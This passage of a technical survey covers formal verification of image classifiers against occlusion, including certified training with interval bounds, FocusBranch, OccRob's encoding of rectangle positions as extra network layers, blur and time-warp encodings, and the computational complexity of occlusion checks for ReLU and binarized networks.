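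Training visits every image many times, so bounding every position at each visit is slow. One shortcut is to bound only a few random positions. The other is to bound one position per class, because with ten classes, all the worst margins can be found at ten positions or fewer. A second network, a U-net, learns to predict the margins at every position, and the program picks a position for each class, favouring those with low predicted margins. Neither shortcut can lead to a false proof, because the final check still covers every position.

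The table gives clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on unaltered images, followed by certified accuracy. Each figure is an average over three small networks.

| Images and patch | Trained on all positions | Ten guided positions | Ten random positions | One random position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2×2 | 98.5% / 91.5% | 98.6% / 88.9% | 98.6% / 87.7% | 98.5% / 82.9% |
| MNIST, 5×5 | 92.0% / 60.4% | 95.0% / 53.1% | 95.6% / 49.6% | 96.9% / 24.1% |
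| CIFAR-10, 2×2 | 50.9% / 39.9% | 52.4% / 36.0% | 51.9% / 35.6% | 53.6% / 21.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 5×5 | 33.5% / 22.0% | 37.9% / 18.8% | 38.8% / 18.6% | 43.6% / 6.1% |

For 2×2 patches on CIFAR-10, training took 56.4 GPU-hours with all positions, 3.7 with ten guided ones and 0.8 with ten random ones. The time saved can be used to train a larger network. Chiang and colleagues estimated that a wide five-layer network would need about 15 days to train on all positions. With twenty positions, it trained in less than a day and reached 51.9% certified accuracy for 2×2 patches and 30.3% for 5×5 patches, well above the small networks' results. For this network and 5×5 patches, random selection did slightly better than guided selection, although Chiang and colleagues describe guided selection as consistently better.

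Training for certification lowers accuracy on ordinary images. The wide network can reach about 89% on clean CIFAR-10 photographs, but the versions trained for certification got 65.8% and 47.8%. Mao and colleagues offer an explanation based on two linear layers with no zero weights that together turn d inputs into d outputs. For IBP to be exact, only 2d − 1 of the d² combined weights can have freely chosen signs, which is 19 out of 100 when d is 10. Training on interval bounds pushes a network towards this restricted form. By 2023, the leading methods used interval bounds only in part, for example by propagating small boxes around harmful inputs.

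On networks trained this way, the bounds are fairly tight. When Chiang and colleagues attacked their certified networks, accuracy under attack was only 2.3 to 4.2 percentage points above certified accuracy across the two datasets and two patch sizes. The true robust accuracy lies between the two, apart from sampling error, which arises because they attacked only 400 images per dataset. On an undefended MNIST network, the same attack with a 5×5 patch cut accuracy from 98.5% to 3.3%.

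Chiang and colleagues found that a network trained against squares also had some protection against other shapes, which they certified separately. For patches of about 25 pixels on MNIST, certified accuracy was 59.7% for the square, 50.9% for the worst of several rectangles and 32.4% for a line. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 30.3%, 25.1% and 29.0%. They thought the method unlikely to scale to ImageNet, where a 41×41 patch has 33,856 possible positions, and later defences against patches used other methods.

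### Limiting the number of changed pixels instead

The set of all images that differ from the original in at most w·h pixels also contains every occluded image, because a w×h rectangle changes at most w·h pixels, wherever it is placed and whatever fills it. If the label is constant on that set, the occlusion property holds, and the verifier does not have to consider placements.

A limit on the number of changed pixels lets them be anywhere, so it also allows changes that no single rectangle of that size could make. Take the image (1, 1, 1) again, with weights (1, 0, 1) and a bias of −0.5, which gives a score of 1.5. A two-pixel rectangle can cover only one of the outer pixels, so the score stays at 0.5 or more whatever the rectangle contains. Changing two pixels separately can turn both outer ones black, which lowers the score to −0.5. On a 28×28 digit, a 5×5 rectangle has 576 placements,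 but there are about 10⁴⁷ ways to choose 25 pixels.

A verifier doesn't have to list the possible changes. Chiang and colleagues adapt interval bound propagation by changing only how the first layer is bounded. If k pixels may change, each by at most 1, a first-layer neuron can move by at most the sum of its k largest absolute weights. The later layers use the usual rules. The bound is loose because it uses the worst k changes for each neuron separately, although all the neurons receive the same image. Small convolutional filters make it looser. A 3×3 filter on a greyscale image has nine weights, so if ten pixels may change, the bound for every neuron has to allow for a change in all of its inputs.

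Fully connected networks, where each first-layer neuron takes the whole image as input, did much better. Trained on these bounds, they reached a certified accuracy of 90.8% on MNIST for four changed pixels and 86.8% for ten. A 3×3 rectangle covers nine pixels, so their certified accuracy against 3×3 occlusions with any contents is at least 86.8%. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy for ten pixels was 25.6%.

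Deng, He and colleagues (2026), in *FocusBranch*, aim for precise answers on networks that need no special training for interval bounds. Their verifier bounds each neuron from below and above by linear functions of the pixels, which keeps some of the links that intervals lose. To find a function's lowest value, it computes how far each pixel alone could lower it, then adds up the k largest reductions. With two changes to the first three-pixel classifier's input, this gives the true minimum of −1.5, because darkening either outer pixel only raises the score. The rule based on weights alone gives −3.5.

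If the bound on the margin isn't positive, FocusBranch splits the problem. Each subproblem has a "focus set" of pixels and limits how many changes may fall outside it. The program can replace a focus set with smaller, overlapping ones that together cover every combination of changes. For instance, every pair from pixels 1, 3, 7 and 8 lies in {1, 3, 7}, {1, 3, 8} or {3, 7, 8}. It can also fix one more changed pixel at a time. Before starting, it samples subproblems to estimate which plan will be fastest. It passes any case it can't split further to an exact solver, which returns a proof or a counterexample.

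Deng and colleagues tested 13 networks, five of which had been trained to resist changes to a few pixels. They first removed images for which an attack had found a counterexample. The last column shows the largest rectangle that each budget covers.

| Changed pixels | Images left to verify | Proved | Share proved | Largest rectangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 954 | 952 | 99.8% | 1×3 |
| 4 | 849 | 839 | 98.8% | 2×2 |
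| 5 | 740 | 641 | 86.6% | 1×5 |
| 6 | 646 | 367 | 56.8% | 2×3 |

At five pixels, the strongest earlier verifier proved 375 of the 740 cases. The shares are lower if the removed images are counted. In the six-pixel test, FocusBranch proved the property for a third of the original 1,100 images. Most of the 454 removed images had a known counterexample, so no verifier could have proved the property for them.

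The computations ran on a server with four H100 graphics cards and were limited to half an hour per image for most networks. Deng and colleagues tried only three changed pixels, too few to cover a 2×2 square, on the CIFAR-10 network and on the largest digit network, which has 34,688 neurons.

Six pixels make up 0.8% of a digit image, while a 5×5 rectangle covers 3.2%. For a 2×3 rectangle, the few-pixel approach requires ruling out about 3 × 10¹⁴ sets of pixels, although the rectangle has only 702 placements in a given orientation. The occlusion property may still hold even if the few-pixel property fails because of six scattered pixels.

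## OccRob: positions between pixels, encoded as extra network layers

In a camera image, the edges of a sticker on a road sign usually cut across pixels, and each of those pixels mixes the sticker's colour with the colour beside it. Enumerating whole-pixel placements misses these images, and so does interval propagation with one box per placement. Guo and colleagues' tool, OccRob, makes the rectangle's position an input to the network, so a verifier can check a range of positions at once, including fractional ones.

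### From a position to an occluded image

Take a 5×5 rectangle whose left edge is at column 7.4. It covers 60% of column 7, all of columns 8 to 11 and 40% of column 12. Call this share u for each column and v for each row. OccRob combines the two into an occlusion factor s for each pixel:

s = ReLU(u + v − 1)

A pixel with the original value x, under a rectangle of colour c, then takes the value

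x′ = x − s(x − c)

A fully covered pixel has s = 1 and becomes c, while an untouched one has s = 0 and keeps its value. A pixel with s = 0.5 ends up halfway between its original value and c.

Neurons can compute all of this. For column i, the first added layer computes ReLU(a − i) and ReLU(i + 1 − a − w), which measure how much of the column lies outside the rectangle's left and right edges. The second layer subtracts both from 1 and applies ReLU, which gives u. Other neurons in these two layers compute v from b and h. The third layer has one neuron per pixel, which computes s, and the fourth outputs the occluded image. The original image and the colour are constants in the fourth layer's weights and biases, so OccRob has to build new layers for each image, which takes about a tenth of a second. Because the colour is a constant, each proof for a uniform occlusion covers only one colour.

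Guo and colleagues illustrate the layers with a 2×2 image whose pixel values, row by row, are [0.4, 0.6, 0.55, 0.72]. A black one-pixel rectangle first covers the top right pixel and then moves down by half a pixel.

| Step | Column 2, row 1 | Column 2, row 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Column shares u | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Row shares v | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Occlusion factors s | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0.5, 0, 0.5 |
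| Occluded image | [0.4, 0, 0.55, 0.72] | [0.4, 0.3, 0.55, 0.36] |

In the second position, the rectangle half covers both pixels in the right-hand column, and each loses half its brightness.

OccRob feeds the occluded image into the classifier. The combined network takes the rectangle's position (a, b) and size w × h as inputs and returns the class scores. The classifier is robust if the original label keeps the highest score for every a and b from 1 to 28, with w and h fixed. Checking this is a standard query, with an interval for each input and a condition on the outputs, so existing verifiers can handle it without any changes specific to occlusion.

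For a uniform occlusion, only the rectangle's two position coordinates vary, instead of 784 pixels. The pixels change together, as they do under a real rectangle, so a box of positions contains only images that the rectangle can produce, unlike a single box of pixel intervals for all placements.

Non-uniform occlusions need more inputs, because each covered pixel can change by its own amount. Guo and colleagues count one extra input per covered pixel, which gives 29 inputs in total for a 5×5 rectangle on a greyscale image, but the wiring they describe seems to need an extra input for every pixel of the image.

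### Corners and partial changes

Bilinear interpolation, a common way of blending pixels, would multiply the two shares, giving s = uv, the fraction of the pixel's area that the rectangle covers. Layers made of weighted sums and ReLUs can't compute the product of two varying numbers exactly. OccRob instead uses ReLU(u + v − 1), which a single neuron can compute. The two formulas agree whenever u or v is 0 or 1, which includes every whole-pixel position and the straight edges of the rectangle. At its corners, OccRob's value can be lower by up to 0.25.

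In the 2×2 example, suppose the black pixel moves to column 1.5 and row 1.5, where it overlaps all four pixels equally. Every share is 0.5, so every s is 0 and the image doesn't change. Bilinear interpolation would darken each pixel by a quarter, giving [0.3, 0.45, 0.4125, 0.54]. Larger rectangles are affected less. A 5×5 rectangle halfway between pixels in both directions loses only its corners, which total one twenty-fifth of its area.

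The choice of formula can still change whether a classifier is judged robust. Suppose all four pixels of the 2×2 image are white, and the classifier's score is 0.1 minus the smallest darkening among them, which a ReLU network can compute. In OccRob's model, at least one pixel always keeps its full brightness, so the score stays at 0.1 and the classifier is robust. With bilinear interpolation, the score falls to −0.15 when the rectangle is in the middle, so the classifier is not robust. OccRob's guarantee therefore applies only to its own model of partial coverage.

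The same method could cover bilinear interpolation if the verifier added an unknown amount between 0 and 0.25 to s at each corner. For a range of positions one pixel wide in each direction, this adds four inputs. The check would be sound, but it might report violations that no actual position produces.

OccRob makes a second approximation for non-uniform occlusions. If a pixel may change by δ when fully covered, it should change by sδ when a fraction s of it is covered. Guo and colleagues write this product with logarithms and exponentials in their proof, but Marabou, the solver that OccRob uses, supports neither. The program therefore computes ReLU(s + δ − 1), with separate neurons for negative changes. For a half-covered pixel and δ = 0.1, the product is 0.05, but the ReLU expression gives 0. With a threshold of 0.1, a pixel can't change at all until the rectangle covers more than 90% of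 it.

For thresholds up to 0.5, the fractional positions add no new images. A 5×5 rectangle between two whole-pixel positions touches six columns, but it can cover at most five of them by more than half, and the same goes for rows. At these thresholds, the pixels that can change therefore always fit under some whole-pixel placement, which already allows changes at least as large. All the tabulated results for non-uniform occlusions use thresholds in this range, so if the program works as described, they are results about whole-pixel placements.

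The definition and the added layers also don't limit the changed pixel values to the range from black to white. For instance, a black background pixel may become −0.4. Proofs remain valid, since they just cover more images than necessary, but a counterexample could contain pixel values that no image has.

### How the solver reaches a verdict

Marabou is based on satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), a method for deciding whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions has a solution. To check robustness, OccRob gives it conditions that are met only by a position in the permitted range at which another class scores at least as high as the original one. If the conditions have no solution, robustness is proved. Otherwise, the solution is a counterexample.

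The three-pixel classifier with weights (−2, 3, −2) and bias 2.5 shows how a solver can rule out counterexamples at infinitely many positions. Suppose a black rectangle two pixels wide slides along the image (1, 1, 1), with its left edge a anywhere from 1 to 3. For a between 1 and 2, the occluded image is (a − 1, 0, 2 − a) and the score is always 0.5. For a between 2 and 3, the image is (1, a − 2, 0) and the score is 3a − 5.5, which is at least 0.5. The score is above 0 in both cases, so these two calculations prove the property for every real position. If the rectangle is one pixel wide, the score for a between 1 and 2 is 8.5 − 5a. This reaches 0 at a = 1.7, so the solver could return a = 1.8 as a counterexample.

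In a real network, the cases come from the ReLUs, each of which either outputs 0 or passes its input on unchanged. Once the solver has chosen one of these options for every ReLU, the network is linear, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities, can check whether a solution exists. With n ReLUs there are up to 2ⁿ combinations, although a solver can discard many of them together when the choices for a few ReLUs already lead to a contradiction. The worst case is still exponential, which fits Guo and colleagues' claim that the problem is NP-complete.

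By this measure the added layers are large. For a uniform occlusion on a 28×28 image they contain 952 ReLUs, while the smallest digit classifier in the experiments has 70. OccRob therefore divides the columns and rows into sub-ranges and sends the solver a separate query for each combination. If a combination runs from one whole column to the next and from one whole row to the next, the state of every added ReLU is known in advance except those for the rectangle's four corner pixels. The queries are independent, so many can run in parallel.

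OccRob also splits the problem by label. A digit has nine possible wrong labels, and OccRob creates a separate query for each. It starts with the wrong label that scored highest on the original image and stops as soon as it finds a counterexample. On the medium-sized traffic-sign network, this ordering made checks of non-robust images up to 5 times as fast. Splitting the positions made them up to 24 times as fast. It also made checks of robust images, where the solver has to complete every query, up to 8 times as fast.

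### Results on digits and traffic signs

Guo and colleagues tested six fully connected networks. Three classify MNIST digits, with accuracies of 96% to 99%, and three distinguish seven types of German traffic sign, with accuracies of 79% to 83%. The networks have between 70 and 1,300 ReLUs. The tests used the first 30 images of each dataset and ran on a 32-core workstation, with a limit of 60 seconds per query. Verifying one image takes many queries, so it can take much longer than 60 seconds.

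The table shows how many of the 30 digits counted as robust to non-uniform 5×5 occlusions, followed by the share of queries that reached the time limit. The threshold is the largest change allowed to any covered pixel.

| Threshold | 70 ReLUs | 600 ReLUs | 1,100 ReLUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | – | 25 (0%) | – |
| 0.10 | 29 (0%) | 24 (0%) | 29 (0.04%) |
| 0.20 | 27 (0%) | 20 (3.3%) | 26 (2.2%) |
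| 0.30 | 22 (0%) | 16 (5.5%) | 25 (9.2%) |
| 0.40 | 9 (1.6%) | 8 (7.3%) | 24 (15.3%) |
| 0.50 | 5 (2.8%) | – | 13 (23.1%) |

For the medium network, the number of robust digits fell from 25 to 8 as the threshold rose from 0.05 to 0.40. The average time for a robust digit rose from about two minutes to nearly six.

The figures for robust images may be too high where many queries timed out. An image with an unfinished query and no counterexample is undecided, yet the robust and non-robust digits in every row add up to 30. Every unfinished query might belong to an image for which another query found a counterexample, but Guo and colleagues don't explain how they counted images with unfinished queries. The figure is most doubtful for the largest network at a threshold of 0.50, where almost a quarter of the queries timed out.

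The traffic-sign networks were far less robust. At a threshold of 0.05, between 50% and 61% of the signs were robust to 5×5 occlusions. At 0.40, the three networks had 0, 2 and 1 robust signs. The totals for each network are 21 to 23 images instead of 30, perhaps because the networks misclassified the others.

For uniform occlusions, the experiments compared OccRob's speed with that of a direct encoding, which gives the solver the occlusion rule as separate logical conditions instead of network layers. The direct encoding also ran in parallel and used a form of position splitting. For 5×5 occlusions on the medium digit network, OccRob took an average of 113.01 seconds per image and the direct encoding took 803.40. The largest relative gap was on the smallest traffic-sign network, where OccRob took 6.11 seconds and the direct encoding took 190.81. The true gaps may be wider, because 76% of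 the direct encoding's queries on the medium digit network stopped at the time limit, compared with 1.4% of OccRob's.

Some of the times fell as the rectangle grew. On the smallest traffic-sign network, OccRob needed 30 seconds for a one-pixel occlusion but only 6 for a 5×5 one. This is probably because more images failed, and a failure ends the search early. Guo and colleagues give only times for this experiment, not how many images were robust, so this explanation can't be checked.

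### Is the solver worth its time?

Checking a uniform occlusion at whole-pixel positions doesn't require a solver. Even if the rectangle may extend past the right and lower edges, there are only 784 placements on a digit image. Running the medium network on all of them requires about 190 million multiplications, which should take the same workstation well under a second. Guo and colleagues compare OccRob only with the direct encoding, not with this check, so their sevenfold speed-up is measured against a slow method for a mostly easy question.

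The 113 seconds of solving do produce proofs about positions between pixels. Testing every tenth of a pixel would take 73,441 forward passes per digit, which is only seconds of work for a network this small, and might find failures that the whole-pixel test misses. But the label could still change between two tested positions. A sensible procedure would run these quick tests first and use the solver only on images that pass them.

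For non-uniform occlusions, the solver is more useful even at whole-pixel placements, because there are too many fillings to enumerate. Interval propagation is much faster, but on networks without special training its bounds are often too loose to prove anything. A solver can return an exact answer for these networks given enough time. Guo and colleagues don't report how many of their 30 digits interval propagation would have settled.

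### What verifiers could handle by 2026

OccRob's solver can be replaced, so better verifiers could extend the method to larger networks. Marabou was not among the 13 tools in the 2026 verification competition. According to Ladner and colleagues, the best tools now bound each neuron with linear functions, run on graphics cards and split the problem when the bounds are inconclusive. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding tool, came second with 3,108.

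Several of the competition's image classifiers are larger than OccRob's. One set has seven layers of 250 ReLUs (1,750 in all) and a time limit of about 30 seconds per problem. Another uses VGG-16, a photograph classifier with 138 million parameters, although some of its problems let only one pixel vary. The choice of verifier matters less for small networks. *ModelVerification.jl* (2024) reports average times of 13.60 seconds for Marabou and 8.37 seconds for α,β-CROWN on 45 aircraft-collision networks with 300 neurons each.

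The winner's success rate of 94% doesn't apply to every network, because the entrants vote on which problems to include. In one set of experiments that Ladner and colleagues describe, α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of 60,000 properties undecided with up to 1,000 seconds per image, even though the networks had been trained to make verification easier. Verifiers can also contain bugs. The organisers recorded 94 answers from NeuralSAT, the fourth-placed tool, and one from α,β-CROWN as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample.

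None of the competition problems the organisers describe involves moving a rectangle across an image. The most similar in structure comes from Marabou's developers, who put a generator network in front of a digit classifier. The generator's inputs control the digit's slant, much as OccRob's inputs control the rectangle's position. *ModelVerification.jl* includes an occlusion test with two convolutional networks, 100 images and a 6×6 black block, but it places the block at random. A successful proof therefore doesn't show that the label is the same at every position.

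### Blur and other changes as added layers

Several later projects also put a description of the image change in front of the classifier. *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels* (Brückner and Lomuscio, 2025) does this for blurring, sharpening and camera shake, and cites OccRob as one of the sources of the idea. Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. The paper adds a strength z that runs from 0 for the original image to 1 for the fully blurred one. Each pixel is then its original value plus z times a constant, so one linear layer with one input and no ReLUs describes the whole range.

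The method worked on a ResNet18 with 11.7 million parameters, far larger than OccRob's networks. For 3×3 box blur of any strength up to the maximum, it proved robustness for 32 of 50 CIFAR-10 photographs and found counterexamples for the other 18, in about three minutes per image. With a 9×9 blur, it proved robustness for 10 and found counterexamples for 40. Brückner and Lomuscio also tested the interval method of Mziou-Sallami and Adjed, which covers every blur of a given size at once. It didn't prove robustness for any of 197 images on several networks, even with 3×3 blurs.

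Occlusion is harder to encode than blur because the affected pixels change as the rectangle's edge moves. Time-warping, which shifts parts of a recording forwards or backwards, resembles occlusion more closely than blur does. *Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network* (2026) presents VeriS, a tool that encodes time-warping with the function max(0, 1 − |k|), where k is the distance between two positions in the recording. The same formula gives OccRob's column share for a rectangle one pixel wide.

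The way the layers were written greatly affected how many problems the verifiers could solve. The first version of VeriS used absolute values and separate layers for multiplication and addition, and the verifiers solved none of 1,944 time-warping problems within a minute each. The developers then merged the linear steps and rewrote |k| as ReLU(k) + ReLU(−k), which left the computation unchanged but let the verifiers solve 947 of the problems. Blurring and similar filters were easier, with 3,342 of 3,564 problems solved.

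The experiments with VeriS also support splitting the range of positions, as OccRob does. When a network has only one input, a verifier can divide that input's range or split on the states of individual ReLUs. For one audio and heart-signal filter, α,β-CROWN solved 95% of the problems when it divided the input range and 39% when it split on ReLUs. For one direction of motion blur in images, it solved 77% and 65%, respectively.

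But a small number of inputs doesn't guarantee an easy problem. *veriFIRE* (Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues, 2026) verifies part of an airborne system that looks for wildfires in infrared images. A distant fire is smaller than a pixel, and the sensor's optics spread its light over 5×5 pixels. The added network has four inputs: the fire's horizontal and vertical position within the central pixel, the amount of blur, and the brightness. The property to verify is that the detector still reports the fire for every permitted combination of these inputs.

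α,β-CROWN had up to four hours per query on a graphics card. It proved the property for 548 background images, found counterexamples for 212 and ran out of time on 1,251. The successful proofs took more than two hours on average. Another test varied only the brightness and checked whether a brighter fire ever lowers the detector's confidence below its starting level. The verifier settled all 2,011 of these queries in under five minutes each, and found that confidence could fall below that level for 44% of the images.

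Like OccRob, veriFIRE replaces a function that the verifier can't handle. The function is the sensor manufacturer's blur formula, and Refaeli and colleagues trained a small network to imitate it. The network's error was below the sensor's noise level on the examples they checked, but they haven't proved a limit on the error for every input. The 548 proofs therefore apply to the imitation rather than the formula, and a small error could change the detector's decision if its score is close to the threshold.

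Real images also contain noise that the added layers leave out. *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations* (2026) combines blur with small independent changes to the pixels. For horizontal motion blur alone, α,β-CROWN proved robustness in 169 of 300 cases. With the larger of two noise settings, it proved only 50, and counterexamples rose from 73 to 206, so most of the lost proofs were real failures rather than time-outs. A proof for a noise-free black rectangle might likewise not hold once noise is added, because OccRob's layers for uniform occlusions keep every pixel outside the rectangle at its original value.

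## How hard the check is: ReLU networks and binarized networks

In OccRob's hardest test on digits, almost a quarter of the solver's queries timed out. Better software can reduce such failures, but complexity theory studies whether any algorithm could avoid them on every network. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes is at most a constant multiple of a fixed power of the input's size. Here the input is the network's weights, the image and the size of the rectangle.

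A yes-or-no problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has short evidence that a program can check in polynomial time. Deciding whether some occlusion changes an image's label is in NP because the evidence is the rectangle's placement and contents, which one forward pass can check. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete. A polynomial-time procedure called a reduction can translate any problem in NP into any NP-complete problem. The standard example is Boolean satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true or false to a formula's variables makes the formula true. A polynomial-time algorithm for one NP-complete problem would give one for every problem in NP, so P would equal NP, which few researchers expect.

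Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, so deciding whether the network is robust, which swaps the yes and no answers, is coNP-complete. Verification papers often ignore this distinction, which doesn't affect a complete verifier's running time.

### The gap in OccRob's proof

Guo and colleagues state that checking local occlusion robustness is NP-complete for ReLU networks, even if the occlusion is uniform. But if the colour is fixed and positions are whole pixels, enumeration solves the problem in polynomial time, so it can't be NP-complete unless P = NP. The same is true if the colour can be any of 256 grey levels. The claim could still hold for positions between pixels, which their definition also allows.

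Guo and colleagues conclude that the occlusion check is NP-complete, but their proof doesn't show that it is NP-hard. To show that, they would have to turn every instance of some hard problem into an occlusion check. Instead, they join the occlusion layers to the classifier and treat the check on the combined network as an instance of the reachability problem, which asks whether a network has an input within given limits whose output also meets given limits. Reachability is NP-complete, but special cases of it can be easy. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) shows that it takes only polynomial time if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit. With no ReLUs, it becomes a linear-programming problem, as *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) explains. The appendix to the proof mentions a second step, from the combined network back to the occlusion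 problem, but only lists the components of the two problems.

The other half of the proof, that the problem is in NP, has a gap that is easier to close. This half uses the occlusion's position as evidence, but a position between pixels can have infinitely many decimals, and evidence for NP must have limited length. Sälzer and Lange found the same omission in the original proof for reachability, published with the Reluplex solver. Their repair uses a list of which ReLUs are active as evidence instead. Given that list, the problem becomes a system of linear inequalities, and if the system has a solution, it has one of polynomial size. OccRob's layers for uniform occlusion contain only weighted sums and ReLUs, so the repair works for them too.

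The usual hardness proofs for ReLU networks don't fill the first gap, because they need many inputs. Sälzer and Lange give each variable of the formula its own input x between 0 and 1. To rule out values in between, they use ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which is zero only when x is 0 or 1. (The original proof used an expression that also accepted ½.) This kind of hardness holds even with one hidden layer, and *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) extends it to any region of inputs that contains a ball, however small.

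It follows that proving robustness to non-uniform occlusion is coNP-hard for ReLU networks. If the rectangle covers the whole image and every pixel may vary a little, each pixel is an independent input. A uniform occlusion of known colour has only two free inputs, the rectangle's column and row.

### Two inputs and many layers

With so few inputs, the difficulty depends on the network's depth. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) analyses an algorithm that divides the inputs into regions on which the network is linear and solves a linear program on each. For d inputs and k hidden layers of at most n neurons, the running time is n^(kd) times a polynomial. So if the number of layers is fixed, checking real-valued positions takes polynomial time, contrary to the claim of NP-completeness. But the bound can still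 be too large to help in practice. OccRob's medium digit network has three hidden layers of 200 neurons, so for two inputs n^(kd) is 200⁶, or 6.4 × 10¹³.

Froese and colleagues prove that, if the number of layers is unlimited, it is NP-hard to decide whether a ReLU network with even a single input ever gives a positive output. It is also NP-hard to estimate the network's largest output to within any constant factor. Their input can be any real number, whereas a rectangle's position has limits. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) proves hardness for an input between 0 and 1, using networks with only four neurons per layer.

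The reduction encodes a whole assignment as one number. Each variable becomes a digit in base 4, with 1 for true and 3 for false, so "true, false" becomes 1/4 + 3/16 = 7/16. Successive layers extract the first digit, move the others forward and record which clauses of the formula the assignment satisfies. The unused digits leave gaps between the valid numbers, which the network needs because its output is continuous and can't jump from one digit to the next.

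Most numbers between 0 and 1 don't encode an assignment, so the network also computes a penalty for them. It repeatedly applies a function that equals 4x − 1 between 1/4 and 1/2, 4x − 3 between 3/4 and 1, and 1 elsewhere, with steep ramps in place of the jumps. For 7/16, the function gives 3/4 and then 0, so there is no penalty. For 0.6, it gives 1 every time, so there is a penalty. The final output is 0 for a number that encodes a satisfying assignment. If the formula has no satisfying assignment, the output is at least ½ for every number from 0 to 1, including those on the ramps.

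A result about occlusion follows in a few lines from that of Bournez and colleagues, who don't discuss images themselves. The image has two white pixels, each with value 1, and the occlusion is a black rectangle one pixel wide. As the rectangle's left edge a moves from column 1 to column 2, the first pixel's value, a − 1, rises from 0 to 1. The classifier feeds this value into their network, ignores the other pixel and subtracts ¼ from the output. The label is "positive" if the result is above 0 and "negative" otherwise. The unoccluded image is "positive", because an input of 1 gets the full penalty. The label changes at some position exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

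Guo and colleagues' conclusion is correct for real-valued positions in networks of unlimited depth, although their argument doesn't prove it. In this setting, finding a counterexample is NP-complete and proving robustness is coNP-complete. The same construction works for whole-pixel positions with one unknown colour if the colour can be any real number. The colour, rather than the position, then encodes the assignment.

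This worst-case result depends on extreme precision. With 30 variables, the last digit represents 4⁻³⁰ of a pixel, about 10⁻¹⁸, which is too small for standard 64-bit arithmetic to distinguish near 1. A colour with 256 levels can encode only four base-4 digits. A network trained on photographs of road signs is unlikely to decode such numbers, so the theorem is a poor guide to how long a solver needs on a real classifier. However, Froese and colleagues point out that nobody has identified a natural property of trained networks that would guarantee few linear regions.

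### Binarized networks with free pixels

In a binarized network, each hidden neuron outputs +1 if its weighted sum plus bias is at least 0, and −1 otherwise. The weights are often −1 or +1 as well. These networks suit small devices because they need little memory and computing power. Goyal and Dutta study how hard occlusion checks are for binarized networks, without running experiments.

If each covered pixel can take its own value from 0 to 255, finding a counterexample is NP-complete. The reduction starts from a formula made of clauses, each of which requires at least one of its terms to be true. A term is a variable or its negation. Every variable gets a pixel, and the rectangle covers the whole image. A first-layer neuron compares each pixel with 127.5 and outputs +1 for a light pixel, meaning true, and −1 for a dark one, meaning false. The remaining layers evaluate the formula:

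- A weight of −1 turns a variable into its negation.
- A clause with three terms becomes sign(t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + 2), which is −1 only if all three terms are −1.
- The whole formula, with m clauses, becomes sign(C₁ + … + Cₘ − (m − 1)), which is +1 only if every clause is +1.

The original image must have the label −1. Goyal and Dutta assume this, and choosing pixels that make one clause false guarantees it. The occlusion can then change the label exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula.

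A two-pixel image illustrates the reduction. The formula "p or q, and not both" has two clauses, which become sign(p + q + 1) and sign(−p − q + 1). For two black pixels, the first clause gives −1 and the second +1, so the output is sign(−1 + 1 − 1) = −1. If the occlusion makes one pixel white and leaves the other black, both clauses give +1 and the label changes. A uniform occlusion of both pixels cannot change the label, because it makes them both light or both dark, and one clause then gives −1.

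The hardness requires rectangles that grow with the formula. If all rectangles are 5×5, the number of ways to fill one doesn't grow with the image or the network, so trying them all takes polynomial time, though it is infeasible in practice.

### One unknown colour

If all the covered pixels share one colour c, the problem becomes much easier. For a given placement, the value that enters a first-layer neuron before its sign is taken has the form

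z = m·c + q

where m is the sum of the neuron's weights on the covered pixels, and q is the contribution of the other pixels and the bias. If m isn't zero, z changes sign once, at c = −q/m. If m is zero, the colour has no effect on the neuron.

The later layers receive only −1s and +1s from the first layer. These values stay the same while the colour moves between two neighbouring switches (colours at which a first-layer neuron's output flips), so the class scores stay the same too. A first layer with N neurons has at most N switches, which divide the colours into at most N + 1 intervals. For each placement, testing one colour per interval is therefore enough, apart from a complication at the switches themselves.

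ReLU networks lack this shortcut because an active ReLU passes on a value that still varies with the colour. Neurons in later layers can therefore switch at colours where no first-layer neuron does. For example, 2·ReLU(c) − 4·ReLU(c − ½) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as c goes from 0 to 1. Applying the formula to its own output gives two peaks, and each further repetition doubles the number of peaks. Ten such layers contain 20 ReLUs and produce 1,024 linear pieces, whereas a binarized network with two first-layer neurons has at most three intervals, however many layers follow.

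A ReLU network with only one hidden layer has a similar shortcut. Its scores are linear between switches, so each margin is smallest at a switch or an extreme colour. Checking those colours would catch the earlier example in which black and white pass but mid-grey fails, since its only switch is at 0.5.

### Choosing the test colours

Goyal and Dutta test every switching colour and one colour 0.1 below the lowest. They assume each switching colour belongs to the interval above it. This is true for a neuron whose z rises with c, because z = 0 counts as +1. If z falls as c rises, the switching colour belongs to the interval below, and the algorithm can miss a violation.

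One example is a single-pixel image with value 50 and a network whose only neuron, sign(100 − c), determines the label from the pixel's colour c. The original label is +1. The neuron's output switches only at 100, so the algorithm tests 100 and 99.9. Both give +1, so it returns "robust", although every colour above 100 changes the label.

The fix is to test the colour at each switch, one colour between each pair of neighbouring switches, one below the lowest switch and one above the highest. The switch colours need their own tests because two neurons, one rising and one falling, can both output +1 at the exact colour where they switch. This requires at most 2N + 1 colours per placement, so the running time remains polynomial.

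The algorithm also allows any real number as a colour, including values that no pixel can have. For ordinary images, it should keep only the switches that lie in the range 0 to 255, and test 0 and 255 as well.

The stated running time needs correcting too. Goyal and Dutta give the cost of a forward pass as the product of the widths of all the layers. A fully connected layer needs one multiplication for each pair of neurons in neighbouring layers, so the correct cost is a sum:

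N₁N₂ + N₂N₃ + N₃N₄ + …

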